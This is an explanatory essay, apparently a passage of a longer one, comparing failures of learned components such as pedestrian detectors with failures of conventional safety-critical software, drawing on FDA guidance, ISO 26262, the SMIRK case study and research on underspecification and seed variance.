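# Do failures of learned models differ in kind from failures of conventional software?

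## How safety-critical software and learned components are built and checked

Safety-critical systems are those whose failure can injure people or seriously damage their surroundings, such as aircraft controls, car brakes, ventilators and drug pumps. Software has run many of them for decades. For most of that time it was all conventional software, meaning that programmers wrote every instruction to meet requirements written beforehand.

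A learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, gets its behaviour from training on data. No programmer wrote the rule it uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Neural networks became much more attractive to engineers after 2012, when one called AlexNet sharply outperformed earlier methods at recognising objects in photographs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, lists medical imaging, self-driving vehicles and avionics among the fields where developers now use them.

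Engineers disagree about whether learned components fail in ways that conventional software does not. Aviation, medicine and the car industry each have a standard for safety-critical software, developed around conventional software. Committees can probably extend these standards to learned components if the failures are of a familiar kind. Otherwise, engineers might use an extended standard to certify components that it gives them no way to check.

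### Faults, failures and two kinds of checking

Suppose the programmer of a bedside alarm clock forgot that clocks go forward in spring. The mistake in the code is a fault, a defect that can cause a failure. It has no effect for months, until the alarm rings an hour late one Sunday in spring. The late alarm is a failure because the clock did not do what it should.

Every clock of that model fails on the same morning, and will fail again next year, because every copy runs the same program. The mistake is a systematic fault, a defect of design or specification that produces the same failure whenever its conditions recur. A worn-out buzzer also fails to wake the owner, but buzzers wear out one at a time and unpredictably, so engineers treat such failures as random.

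Software does not wear out, and *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for medical device makers, traces the vast majority of software problems to errors in design and development. It adds that branching, a program's ability to take different paths for different inputs, can hide a defect until long after the product reaches the market. The guidance is still in force, except for a section on production and quality-system software that the agency has since replaced.

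Suppose the clock's written requirement had been "ring 24 hours after the last ring". The programmer implements this correctly, the tests confirm it, and the owner still oversleeps on that Sunday. The clock has passed verification, which checks whether software meets its requirements, but it would fail validation, which checks whether those requirements were right for the people who will use it. FDA distinguishes the two terms, though it notes that many textbooks and journal articles use them interchangeably.

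### An alarm on an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug through a tube into a patient at a set rate. If the tube kinks, the drug stops arriving and an alarm must alert someone. The alarm's software is built and checked in a sequence of steps, each of which produces a document for the next.

Development of safety-critical software starts with hazard analysis. FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps lists a blocked line as a hazard, with causes that include kinked tubing and drug that has precipitated inside the line. It also treats an alarm that stays silent as a hazard. The sensor or speaker may have failed, or someone may have set the alarm's priority or threshold wrongly. A failed speaker is ordinary wear, but a wrong threshold in the shipped software is a systematic fault that will silence the alarm on every pump of that model under the same conditions.

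Engineers derive requirements from the hazards. Because manufacturers keep theirs confidential, Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) provides a mock set for a pump that delivers pain relief, with separate cases for blockages upstream and downstream of the pump. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (2024) notes that most of that pump's alarms respond to hardware problems or to something a sensor detects, but some come from the pump's own logic, for instance to prevent an overdose.

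A good requirement leaves little to interpret. *Model-Driven Development of High-Assurance Active Medical Devices* (2017) includes one for a dialysis machine, similar to the blocked-line alarm: if the software detects no blood flow for more than 120 seconds, it shall stop the blood pump and raise an alarm. Anyone can check whether the machine does this by timing it.

At the design step, engineers work out how the software will meet its requirements. For the dialysis machine, they wrote the requirement as an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the design can reach. The invariant was that the pump is never running when the no-flow clock reads more than 120. They then added an event that stops the pump and triggers the alarm when the clock reaches 120. Mathematical tools can search such a design exhaustively. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025)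 describes a partial example for a family of infusion pumps, in which engineers must show that no pump gives a dose immediately after an alarm. A query can find every alarm state in the design model, and a model checker, a program that explores what the design can do next, tests the property in each. The result applies only to the model, so the remaining steps are partly for checking that the shipped code matches it.

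Programmers turn the design into code, and colleagues read it. At this stage FDA asks for traceability, a documented link between each requirement and the design, code and tests for it. The links run in both directions, so they expose both requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement explains. Requirements are also linked to hazards. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), for example, lists the requirements for a syringe pump in tables with a column for the hazardous situation each one addresses.

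Testing runs from single units of code up to the whole device. Testers write the expected result beforehand, and they may measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. FDA warns that nobody can test every input, and that a test campaign that finds no errors may have been superficial.

The maker gathers the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the pump is safe enough for its stated use. The FDA recommends a traceability analysis to show that every hazardous situation has at least one control and that someone has checked each control in the finished design.

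Suppose that after the pump goes on sale, nurses complain about nuisance alarms, and the maker raises the pressure at which the alarm sounds. Although this changes only one number in one file, change control requires the maker to use the traceability links to find what else the number could affect, and to rerun tests on unmodified parts of the software that the change might have broken. If the change introduces a failure on a case the old version handled correctly, that failure is called a regression.

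### The standards

Three standards codify this way of working. DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft, IEC 62304 covers medical device software, and ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, including their software. All three require more rigorous work where a failure could do more harm. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains how this works for cars. Engineers give each hazard a level, which passes to the safety goal that addresses the hazard and to every requirement derived from that goal. The level determines which techniques developers should use. The letters run in different directions, with level A the most demanding in DO-178C, but class C in IEC 62304 and level D in ISO 26262.

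### A pedestrian detector

Companies rarely publish the whole development of a learned component. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) did so in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They stress that it should never be used in a real vehicle. They made the setting as easy as they could, with an empty country road in clear daylight, a car travelling at no more than 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian. A radar detects objects less than four seconds from collision, the learned detector determines from the camera image whether the object is a person, and the car brakes if it is.

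The work starts much as it does for the pump. The team wrote requirements against two hazards identified in a workshop: missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing ("ghost braking"). These requirements allow some errors. Within 50 metres, the detector may miss the pedestrian in at most 7% of cases. Within 80 metres, it may produce at most one false detection per thousand images. Both limits apply to individual camera images, which arrive ten times a second, so the detector gets further chances to detect a pedestrian it misses in one image.

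Next the team wrote requirements for the data. The pictures had to show pedestrians from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, standing still and running. A table links each data requirement to the detector requirements it supports. For example, the pictures had to cover every angle because the detector had to recognise upright people in any pose. The simulator then produced 4,928 scenes with pedestrians, using eight figures (adults in various clothes, a child, a road worker), and 100 scenes with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, meant to trigger ghost braking.

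Every picture needs a label, here a box around the pedestrian. The simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so a script could draw the boxes. Footage from a real road has no such record, so somebody has to label it. Even the automatic labels had oddities. In one picture, the box seems far too large, probably because of a single stray pedestrian pixel.

Next, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the detector's roughly 7.5 million numerical parameters to reduce a loss function, a number that measures how wrong the detector's answers are on the training pictures. Borg and colleagues ran through the data ten times. They then chose a cut-off of 0.448, on a scale from 0 to 1, above which the system treats a detection as a pedestrian. They chose it using data kept out of training, which machine-learning engineers call the validation set. This is unrelated to validation in FDA's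 sense, and the shared term causes confusion when the two professions meet.

To evaluate the detector, one has to decide when a predicted box is right. The team used a standard measure, intersection over union:

IoU = (area where the predicted and true boxes overlap) / (area the two boxes cover together)

A perfect match scores 1, and the team counted 0.5 or more as correct. Engineers who had not helped build the detector tested it on 208,884 images. The pedestrians in these images were three figures that had not been used in development. Within 50 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in 0.18% of images, well within the limit. But within 80 metres it produced 0.21 false detections per hundred images, about double what the requirement allowed.

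To address this, the design already included a second learned component that rejects images unlike the training data. With it switched on, false detections fell to 0.015 per hundred images, misses within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, and the system now met all its requirements. The merit of this trade depends on how one weighs a missed pedestrian against a needless emergency stop, which the team had decided earlier when it set the 7% figure. Performance was worse than average for pedestrians partly cut off by the edge of the image. The detector alone found 84% of them, and 78% with the second component.

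The team tested the whole braking system last. Their list of conditions allowed 2,430 combinations for scenes with pedestrians, and they ran 25, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. The system braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the pedestrian had started only 15 or 20 metres away. The release package is again a safety case, resting on 34 items of evidence that a University of York method for machine learning prescribes. The work is careful, but it was limited to ideal weather and automatically labelled data, and it used cone shapes as the objects that should not trigger braking.

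### Steps with no counterpart

| Step | Pump alarm | Pedestrian detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis | Blocked line, silent alarm | Missed pedestrian, ghost braking |
| Requirement | What to do, and when | What to recognise, and how often it may be wrong |
| Data collection and labelling | No counterpart | Pictures with a box around each pedestrian |
| Detailed design | Logic for each case | No counterpart |
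| Implementation | Code that people write and read | Parameters that training sets |
| Traceability | Requirement to design, code and test | Requirement to data and test, but not to parameters |
| Testing | Expected result for each case | Error rates on unseen pictures, plus scenarios |
| Change | Edit, then retest what the edit could affect | Retrain, after which any parameter may differ |

The most important gap in the detector's column is detailed design. Salay and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification, which engineers refine in stages, checking each stage against the one above. A set of training pictures is only a sample, so it cannot serve as that specification, and it is not obvious that anyone could write a complete specification of a pedestrian. Engineers can write partial ones, such as a height of less than nine feet, and use them to filter out absurd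 detections, but people seem to learn such categories partly from examples as well. The network's layers are a design of a sort, but they describe how it computes and contain nothing about pedestrians.

Learned components also make change control harder. Retraining a network on the same pictures may produce different parameters, as Salay and colleagues note, so a safety assessment of the old version may not apply to the new one.

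The permitted error rate looks to me like a smaller break than it first appears, and the pump shows why.

Conventional devices also have tolerances. Pump makers, for example, specify how accurate the flow must be. Those tolerances allow for imprecision in motors, tubing and sensors, but not for errors in the alarm logic.

### Three meanings of "different in kind"

People who say that learned components fail differently may mean any of three things, and evidence can bear on each separately.

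People who say that learned models fail differently in kind may mean that the failures have a different cause. Learned models can have defects that conventional software, such as a pump's alarm code, cannot have, such as a mislabelled picture or a gap in the training data. Accident investigations and recall records are the natural places to check how often these defects cause real failures, although recall records seldom show whether the learned component was at fault.

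They may mean that the failures occur under a different pattern of conditions. Once someone has found the alarm clock's fault, they can say in one sentence when the clock will fail. A detector's misses might occur under conditions that are just as easy to state, such as when a figure is at the edge of the picture, or they might be spread across inputs in a way that nobody can summarise. Test results can help show which is the case.

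Or they may mean that the failures must be prevented, detected and repaired in different ways. This meaning is the most relevant to the standards. Whether failures differ in this sense depends on whether a written specification prevents them, whether tests find them, and whether a repair lasts without breaking something else.

Failures that differ in one of these respects need not differ in the others. Salay and colleagues accept that faults in a training set or a learning algorithm are peculiar to machine learning. But they argue that such faults lead to a wrong output for some input, which is how most software fails, so ISO 26262's existing analysis of failures still applies. They nevertheless want the standard to require fault-finding tools made for machine learning. Failures of conventional software can also be alike in one respect and different in another. Two coding mistakes can have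 the same sort of cause, yet one silences the pump's alarm every time and the other does so only when a battery warning sounds in the same second. A single remedy can also work on failures with different causes. Independent testers with new test cases have a fair chance of catching both a wrong alarm threshold and a detector that misses people at the edge of the frame.

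## The case that the failures are the same in kind

The case for treating a detector's missed pedestrian as the same kind of failure as the late alarm clock has five steps:

1. Software does not wear out. If it does the wrong thing on sound hardware, someone made an error in designing it.
2. Design errors include errors in the requirements. Many serious accidents happen while the software does exactly what its requirements ask.
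3. A trained network is a fixed program if its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, stay frozen after release. It gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.
4. A wrong prediction by such a network therefore comes from a systematic fault, like any other software failure.
5. Engineers already have practices for preventing and finding systematic faults, so they can extend those practices to learned components.

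Few authors hold this whole view. The premises about design and requirements come from people who were not writing about learned models, and most of the engineers who have since extended parts of the argument to such models do not conclude that the failures are the same in kind.

### Software as pure design

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, ask whether a program can break in the way a machine can. They distinguish a type, such as a model of starter motor, from its tokens, the individual motors. A token "dysfunctions" if it does its job less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car, but it fails more often than other motors of the same model.

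Copies of a program cannot differ in this way, because they all carry the same instructions. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, every copy will reliably add them. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the copies correctly carry out a design nobody intended, and that only the designer is responsible. If one copy behaves worse than the others, the cause is in the hardware that runs it.

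The argument that the failures are the same in kind also covers harmful side effects. In 2008 a patch for the game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, which is also the name of a file that the operating system needs to start. Several thousand computers would not start afterwards. Every copy of the patch had the same fault, so the mistake was in the design.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this gives software engineers too much control. Running a program today involves many other people and their tools, and they argue that performance can vary as a result without any hardware failure or design error. If they are right, "always a design error" is too strong. The argument about learned components could survive with "usually", though, since its point is that software failures are not like worn teeth on a motor.

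### Accidents in which nothing broke

The premise about requirements comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose book *Engineering a Safer World* describes accidents in which every component met its specification. Her clearest case is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, their sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the lander had touched down, so their program shut off the descent engines, and the lander crashed.

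Leveson uses "failure" only for a component that does not meet its requirements, so in her terms neither the legs nor the software failed. But the lander as a whole did not do what it should. The missing requirement was to ignore the leg sensors while the craft was more than forty metres up.

She also describes an F-18 fighter that was lost after it entered an attitude that engineers had assumed was impossible, so the software could not handle it. This resembles a gap in training data, because in both cases the system encountered a situation its developers had not accounted for.

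According to Leveson, nearly all the serious software accidents of the twenty years before she wrote stemmed from flawed requirements, but she gives no count. Her most concrete data come from Lutz's study of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Most of the safety-related errors came from requirements that differed from what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. Because these errors were caught in testing, and on only two projects, they are weak evidence of how often such errors cause accidents elsewhere.

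Leveson's work supports the claim that conventional software already fails because it lacks the right requirements, but it gives much less support for extending existing practice as it stands. She concludes from this premise that making software more reliable, in the sense of matching its requirements more closely, will do little for safety, and she calls for a new approach to safety engineering.

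### A frozen network as a fixed program

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) comes closest to extending the argument. It analyses a system that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs in camera images and warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches one. The network doesn't change after training, so if it gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time. Pai calls its behaviour deterministic and its responses systematically correct or incorrect.

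This may seem hard to square with the habit of describing networks by their error rates. Pai's definition of failure probability shows how the two fit together:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of [1 if the output for x is wrong, 0 if it is right] × P(x)

Chance enters only through P(x), the probability that a particular input turns up, and not through the bracket. The alarm clock with the daylight-saving fault rings late on one morning in 365, so its failure probability on a randomly chosen morning is about 0.27%. A detector that is wrong on 27 of 10,000 equally likely pictures is also a fixed program, with about the same failure probability.

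Others disagree. Because deep learning is probabilistic, *VEDLIoT* (2022), a paper on deep learning in small connected devices, rejects the assumption that software has only systematic faults. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) likewise describes all machine-learning models as inherently stochastic and therefore subject to random errors.

ISO 26262's own definitions favour Pai here. The standard calls a hardware fault random if it can occur unpredictably during the part's lifetime and follows a probability distribution. A systematic one has a definite cause that "can only be eliminated by a change of the design", the manufacturing process, or something similar. Training does involve chance, and a network's output is often a score between 0 and 1. But a frozen network that misses a pedestrian in a picture will miss the same pedestrian if it gets the picture again,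 and waiting or swapping in a fresh copy will not help. (This assumes hardware that does the arithmetic identically each time, and a network that does not go on learning in use.)

Pai also argues that model failures, especially those caused by small disturbances to the input, stem from requirements that don't adequately define the conditions and inputs the model will encounter. Guidance for conventional airborne software likewise treats a lack of robustness as a requirements problem. On this view, if a detector fails in low sun, its requirements should have included low sun as an operating condition.

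That explanation does not cover every miss. SMIRK's detector sometimes missed pedestrians in conditions its developers had listed. Pai allows for such cases elsewhere in the paper, describing them as imperfect generalisation from the training examples. These misses seem to come from training that did not fully achieve a requirement, rather than from a missing requirement.

Pai also departs from existing practice by giving the network a numerical target. Guidance for conventional airborne software deliberately avoids failure probabilities and relies on a rigorous development process instead. Pai derives the target by treating misses as if they were random, but he warns that engineers cannot use the same assumption to verify the finished system, because successive images from one camera are not independent.

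*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) partly supports his view. It analyzes the shortcomings of a trained model using a standard account of how systems go wrong, in which a fault leads to an error and an error leads to a failure. However, it relies on ISO 26262 only for faults in the software and hardware that run the model. Putting both kinds of fault in one diagram evidently does not require handling them under one standard.

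### Bugs in two driving systems

If learned systems fail like other software, we might expect ordinary mistakes to cause most of their problems. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examines 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that contain learned components. The team found the bugs by searching the projects' records for accepted code changes that fixed something, and two researchers read each change independently.

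Incorrectly implemented algorithms caused 139 bugs, more than any other root cause. Incorrect configuration caused 136, which mostly stopped the software from building. Another 49 were errors in documentation, and 47 were variables given the wrong value. The part that plans the car's path had 135 bugs, compared with 83 in perception, the part that interprets camera, radar and laser data. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a later study of the same two systems, also found that many repairs concerned path planning and the flow of data through the program.

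All this is familiar to software engineers, but the study could hardly have found anything else, because Garcia and colleagues defined root causes as mistakes that developers make in code. Their "data" category covers badly defined data structures, not training data. Of the 55 object detection bugs, 28 were crashes or build errors, and none of the 20 kinds of symptom is a failure to detect an object. When a network misses a cyclist, developers may collect more pictures and retrain it, which might never appear as a bug fix in the code.

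A bug study can include model failures if its categories allow for them, although it counts only the failures that somebody noticed and reported. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They collected the bugs from the project's code records and online chat, and included a category for bugs in the neural network itself. Problems with the interface to particular car models made up 31% of the bugs, and planning and control made up 26%, which leaves about 43% for the network, the hardware and the user interface together.

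The 499 bugs do support the narrower point that a car with learned components still contains a great deal of conventional software, which needs conventional checking.

### Applying an old method to training

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a step-by-step search for what can go wrong. In process FMEA, a version common in car factories, a team lists the ways each step of making a part could fail and decides which to deal with first. In *The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, who work mainly at the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics, apply this method to making a learned model. Their version divides the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release.

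For each possible failure the team scores its severity, how often its cause is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose a team is preparing training pictures for a pedestrian detector, and each picture should come with a measured distance to the pedestrian. The distance sensor often returns nothing for people in dark coats. A script deletes every picture without a distance, which removes most of the pictures of people in dark coats from the training data. The row below takes its wording from the template by Schmitt and colleagues, but the example is made up, as are the scores, which use the usual scales of 1 to 10.

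| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values |
| Best practice | Standardise data cleaning procedures |
| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detection | 6 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 4 × 6 = 216 |

If the team changes the script to report what it deletes, someone will probably notice the missing coats. The detection score might then drop to 2, and the risk priority number to 72.

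This extends existing practice in a form that a safety assessor would recognise at once. However, some of the remedies in the template do not clearly fit the problems they are paired with. For incorrectly scaled data, the suggested remedy is to automate the creation of new features, which would not obviously catch the mistake. Schmitt and colleagues also leave a demonstration of the method to future work. They do distinguish learned models from other software, saying that learned models often work as black boxes and that traditional verification methods are difficult to apply to them.

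The detection score is the hardest part of the row to fill in. A team can judge whether it would notice a script deleting pictures much more easily than whether anyone would notice that the finished network has learned something wrong from the remaining pictures.

### Whether anyone can find the fault

The main objection to the whole argument is that calling a fault systematic does not help an engineer find the conditions that trigger it before someone gets hurt.

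A reviewer could find the alarm clock's faulty date calculation by reading the code, but no single parameter in SMIRK's detector is the mistake. If the detector fails on a picture, it will fail on that picture every time, but a camera on a moving car almost never takes the same picture twice. To use this repeatability, engineers need a broader description of when the detector fails, such as "people in dark coats at dusk", but one may not exist.

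Defenders can reply that conventional software is often no easier to understand or check. De Haas and Houkes say it has become too complex for any technique to reliably locate every fault. Leveson writes that it is "possible and even quite easy to build software that we cannot understand". Being able to read the code would not have saved the Mars Polar Lander, because the code matched its requirements. Asking what the leg sensors do during descent might have saved it, and engineers can ask that sort of question about a learned detector too.

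This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that only learned components have hidden faults. It also gives a good reason to keep analysing hazards and questioning requirements closely, neither of which depends on reading the fault in the code. It is less convincing for practices that do, such as code review. Once investigators understood why the lander was lost, they could state the repair in one sentence about forty metres, and a programmer could check that the new code followed it. A team whose detector misses people in dark coats can add more pictures of such people to the training data, but it cannot read the new weights to see whether the fault is gone.

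## The case that the failures differ in kind

The case that the failures differ in kind starts from the fact that engineers usually use a learned component when nobody can write down the rule they need. If nobody has specified which outputs are right, a wrong output violates no stated requirement. No reviewer can trace it to a line of code. The developers also expected some wrong outputs from the start, even if they carried out every step correctly.

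SMIRK's missed pedestrians fit this description, since its requirements allowed for some misses and nobody could trace any one of them to a particular parameter.

*Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that bad behaviour in modern AI systems comes from the combined effect of large parts of the training data rather than from any single bad item. That claim is about systems trained on thousands of gigabytes, more than anyone could read. One person could look through all of SMIRK's pedestrian scenes, and a few bad labels might well matter in a set that small.

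### Training as a way of finding requirements

In the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) explains how the lack of a specification affects the idea of a bug. He compares training to requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a system should do, as he did in his 2020 essay "Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering".

An engineer who writes the requirements for an infusion pump generalises from interviews with nurses and from regulations. A training algorithm similarly generalises from examples to a rule. Kästner suggests that we can therefore regard the trained model as a specification, derived from data instead of interviews. Turning that specification into a running program is mostly automatic and seldom causes failures.

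If the model is itself the specification, engineers have nothing to verify it against. They can only validate it, which for Kästner means asking whether it fits the problem well enough to be useful. He advises engineers to avoid the term "model bug".

The comparison also supports the opposing view, that the failures are of the same kind. If a missed pedestrian is a kind of requirements error, then so are many of the conventional accidents Leveson describes. The difference, as Kästner points out, is that people find most learned models hard to interpret. A nurse can read a written requirement and object to it, but she can't do that with a model's few million parameters.

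### Which errors of a 99% accurate classifier are defects

One of Kästner's examples of conventional software is a function that takes a date and returns the next one. Suppose its programmer believed that April, June, September and November have 31 days. The function would be wrong on four days a year, though right on about 99% of dates. All four errors are defects, because the calendar determines the right answer for every date. Correcting the month lengths fixes them without changing the other 361 answers.

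Suppose a network sorts pictures of blood cells into normal and abnormal, and gets 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures right. Kästner says a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model, so by that standard none of the 100 errors is a defect on its own.

He does not conclude that 99% is good enough. If one in 2,000 people at a cancer screening has the disease, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time and misses every case. He recommends measuring accuracy separately on chosen subsets of the test data. Suppose 40 of the 100 blood cell errors involve one rare type of cell, and the test set has only 50 pictures of that type. The network gets four in five of them wrong. That problem is easy to state, and the team can set a required accuracy for that type and collect more pictures, so it seems reasonable to call it a defect.

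The other 60 errors may have no pattern that anyone can see. One way to learn more is to train the network again with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, cite a useful approximation: two networks trained this way disagree with each other about as often as each of them is wrong. (It applies when the networks' stated confidence matches how often they are right.) With only two possible answers, the networks disagree exactly where one of them is wrong and the other isn't:

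disagreements = errors of the first + errors of the second − 2 × shared errors

100 = 100 + 100 − 2 × 50

The two networks would share about 50 errors, probably including most of those on the rare cell. Each would also get about 50 pictures wrong that the other got right.

Those 50 are hard to classify. Each is a failure for the patient, and a systematic one in Pai's terms, but the team made no mistake that explains it, and the other seed would have been no better overall. The two sides can agree on all this and still disagree about whether to call each failure a fault, a word engineers normally use for something a person got wrong and can fix.

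### Equal scores, different rules

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why retraining can change a model's behaviour without changing its score. It calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training.

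Their simplest example is an epidemic model with no neural network in it. Each infected person infects β others per day at first, and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early case counts reveal that difference and nothing more. Two made-up pairs of values show the problem:

β = 0.5, D = 4: growth rate 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25

β = 0.35, D = 10: growth rate 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25

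Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 36%. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The pair their fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

Underspecification is a different problem from misleading data. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes an example of misleading data from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers used children's chest scans as the comparison group for Covid-19 patients and their models learned to tell adults from children. Retraining with another random seed would probably have produced the same wrong rule, because the data favoured it. When training is underspecified, a good rule and a bad one fit the data equally well, and which one the model learns can depend on chance.

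To test for the effect in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks using ResNet-50, a standard baseline at the time, and changed only the random seed. On ordinary held-out pictures, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

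However, the drop from 76% to 20% is far larger than the differences between networks. All 50 were bad at pixelated pictures, so testing any one of them would have revealed the problem. The spread also depended on the kind of damage, and was only 0.3 points when the team altered the brightness instead. A smaller experiment tested something closer to a medical device, ten models that look for diabetic eye disease. They varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

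These networks are old, but newer work has found the same effect. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting values of the last layer. In their main experiments, all but two of 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet some patients' results depended on which network was used. The networks disagreed on 1.2% of the images in one group trained on blood cells, and on 50% in one trained on breast ultrasound. These figures count every image on which even one of the 50 networks disagreed with the rest, so any two networks would have disagreed much less often. When a larger network improved accuracy, disagreement fell.

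Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a much larger spread in how often networks could be proved to resist tiny changes to their input. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, again changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 99.5% and varied by 0.057 points. They then used a proof tool to check, for each of 100 pictures, whether any tiny change to the pixels could alter a network's answer. The tool ruled this out for 54.3% of the pictures on average, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 points. The standard deviation was at most 11.8 points for networks that had to spot frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Le and Cao gave the tool five minutes per picture, so a low score may partly reflect proofs that ran out of time. Ten networks of one design are also a small sample.

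### What a record of careful work is worth

These results lead to an argument about standards such as DO-178C, although none of the researchers set out to assess them. Suppose an assessor receives the development files for all 50 of the ResNet-50 networks. The data requirements, labels, training code and review minutes are identical, and the test scores are nearly identical. The seeds differ, but they are arbitrary numbers from which she can infer nothing about safety. She must therefore draw the same conclusions about all 50 networks from the files. If some of them would fail in conditions that the tests left out, she cannot tell which ones. By approving the process, she has certified little about how any particular network will behave in those conditions.

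How much this matters depends on how much the networks differ. The process produced networks whose ordinary accuracy differed by only a fraction of a point, so a record of careful work is good evidence about average behaviour in conditions like those in the training data. It is weaker evidence about behaviour with a new camera or in unusual weather.

Following a standard does not determine the finished program in conventional software either. Two teams that follow the same standard from the same requirements will write different programs with different faults. But much of the evidence each team submits is about the particular program it wrote, because reviewers have read the code and traced it to the requirements. Nobody can do that with a network's parameters, so the assessor has to rely much more on tests of the finished network.

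D'Amour and colleagues recommend tests of this sort for behaviour that ordinary held-out scores do not guarantee. A standard could require them for the exact network a developer ships. Le and Cao warn that a network chosen because it tests well may only have been lucky. They split their 100 pictures into halves and compared each network's results on the two. The correlation between the halves was above 0.96 for digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars pictures. With ten networks and 50 pictures in each half, the low figure is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a developer who tests several networks and ships the best should test it again on new data.

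### Unfinished requirements and impossible ones

Conventional requirements are incomplete too, as the Mars Polar Lander showed. Kästner acknowledges that comprehensive specifications are rare in practice, that engineers routinely work with vague ones, and that few of the challenges of building products with machine learning are entirely new. He does not claim that the old methods no longer apply.

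Those who see a difference in kind reply that an unfinished specification differs from one that nobody can finish. One added requirement would have filled the gap in the lander's specification. But a team that adds "including people in dark coats" to the definition of a pedestrian still has to think of people carrying ladders, people in costume and people half hidden by a bus.

This reply is right about complete specifications, but a team can still write partial ones. Kästner gives the example of a cancer model whose answer should stay the same if someone crops the picture slightly:

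f(x) = f(crop(x)) for every picture x

Testers can check this without knowing whether the patient has cancer. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the model has violated a stated requirement. Requirements on the data also help. *Machine Learning with Requirements* argues that specifying and verifying requirements can reduce the risk of unintended behaviour. A rule that both groups of chest scans must cover the same ages would have exposed the Covid-19 mistake before training. Each added requirement leaves fewer wrong outputs that violate none, though a team probably could not eliminate them all.

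A second objection is that some learned functions do have a complete specification. Engineers may train a network to reproduce a table of known answers, as they did for the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system. Anyone can compare the network's output with the table, entry by entry, and every mismatch is an error in the same sense that 31 April is.

Salay and colleagues suggest that a standard can require engineers to program a function conventionally if they can fully specify it. Engineers would then use learned components only for tasks like recognising pedestrians, where the argument from missing specifications applies. But they may have good reasons to use a network even for a fully specified function, for instance if a lookup table would take up too much memory. The argument's first premise then fails because the function has a specification, although engineers still can't trace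 a mismatch between the network and that specification to a line of code.

If programmers wrote a pedestrian detector by hand, using rules about upright shapes and moving legs instead of machine learning, they would still have no complete specification to work from and would still expect it to miss some people. Both problems come from the task itself. But when the detector missed someone, a programmer could find the rule that rejected the person and change it.

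## The case for keeping system safety practice and changing component assurance

An engineer can accept much of both arguments. A frozen network's wrong answers are systematic, and nobody can find their cause by reading its parameters. The middle position is that engineers should keep the practices that work for any part that may fail, such as hazard analysis, independent safeguards, change control and incident reporting. They should replace the practices that depend on reading how the part works, such as code review and traceability to the code, with new kinds of evidence about the learned component. SMIRK's developers worked roughly this way, starting with an ordinary hazard workshop and then writing requirements for training images.

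### What the National Academies committee would keep

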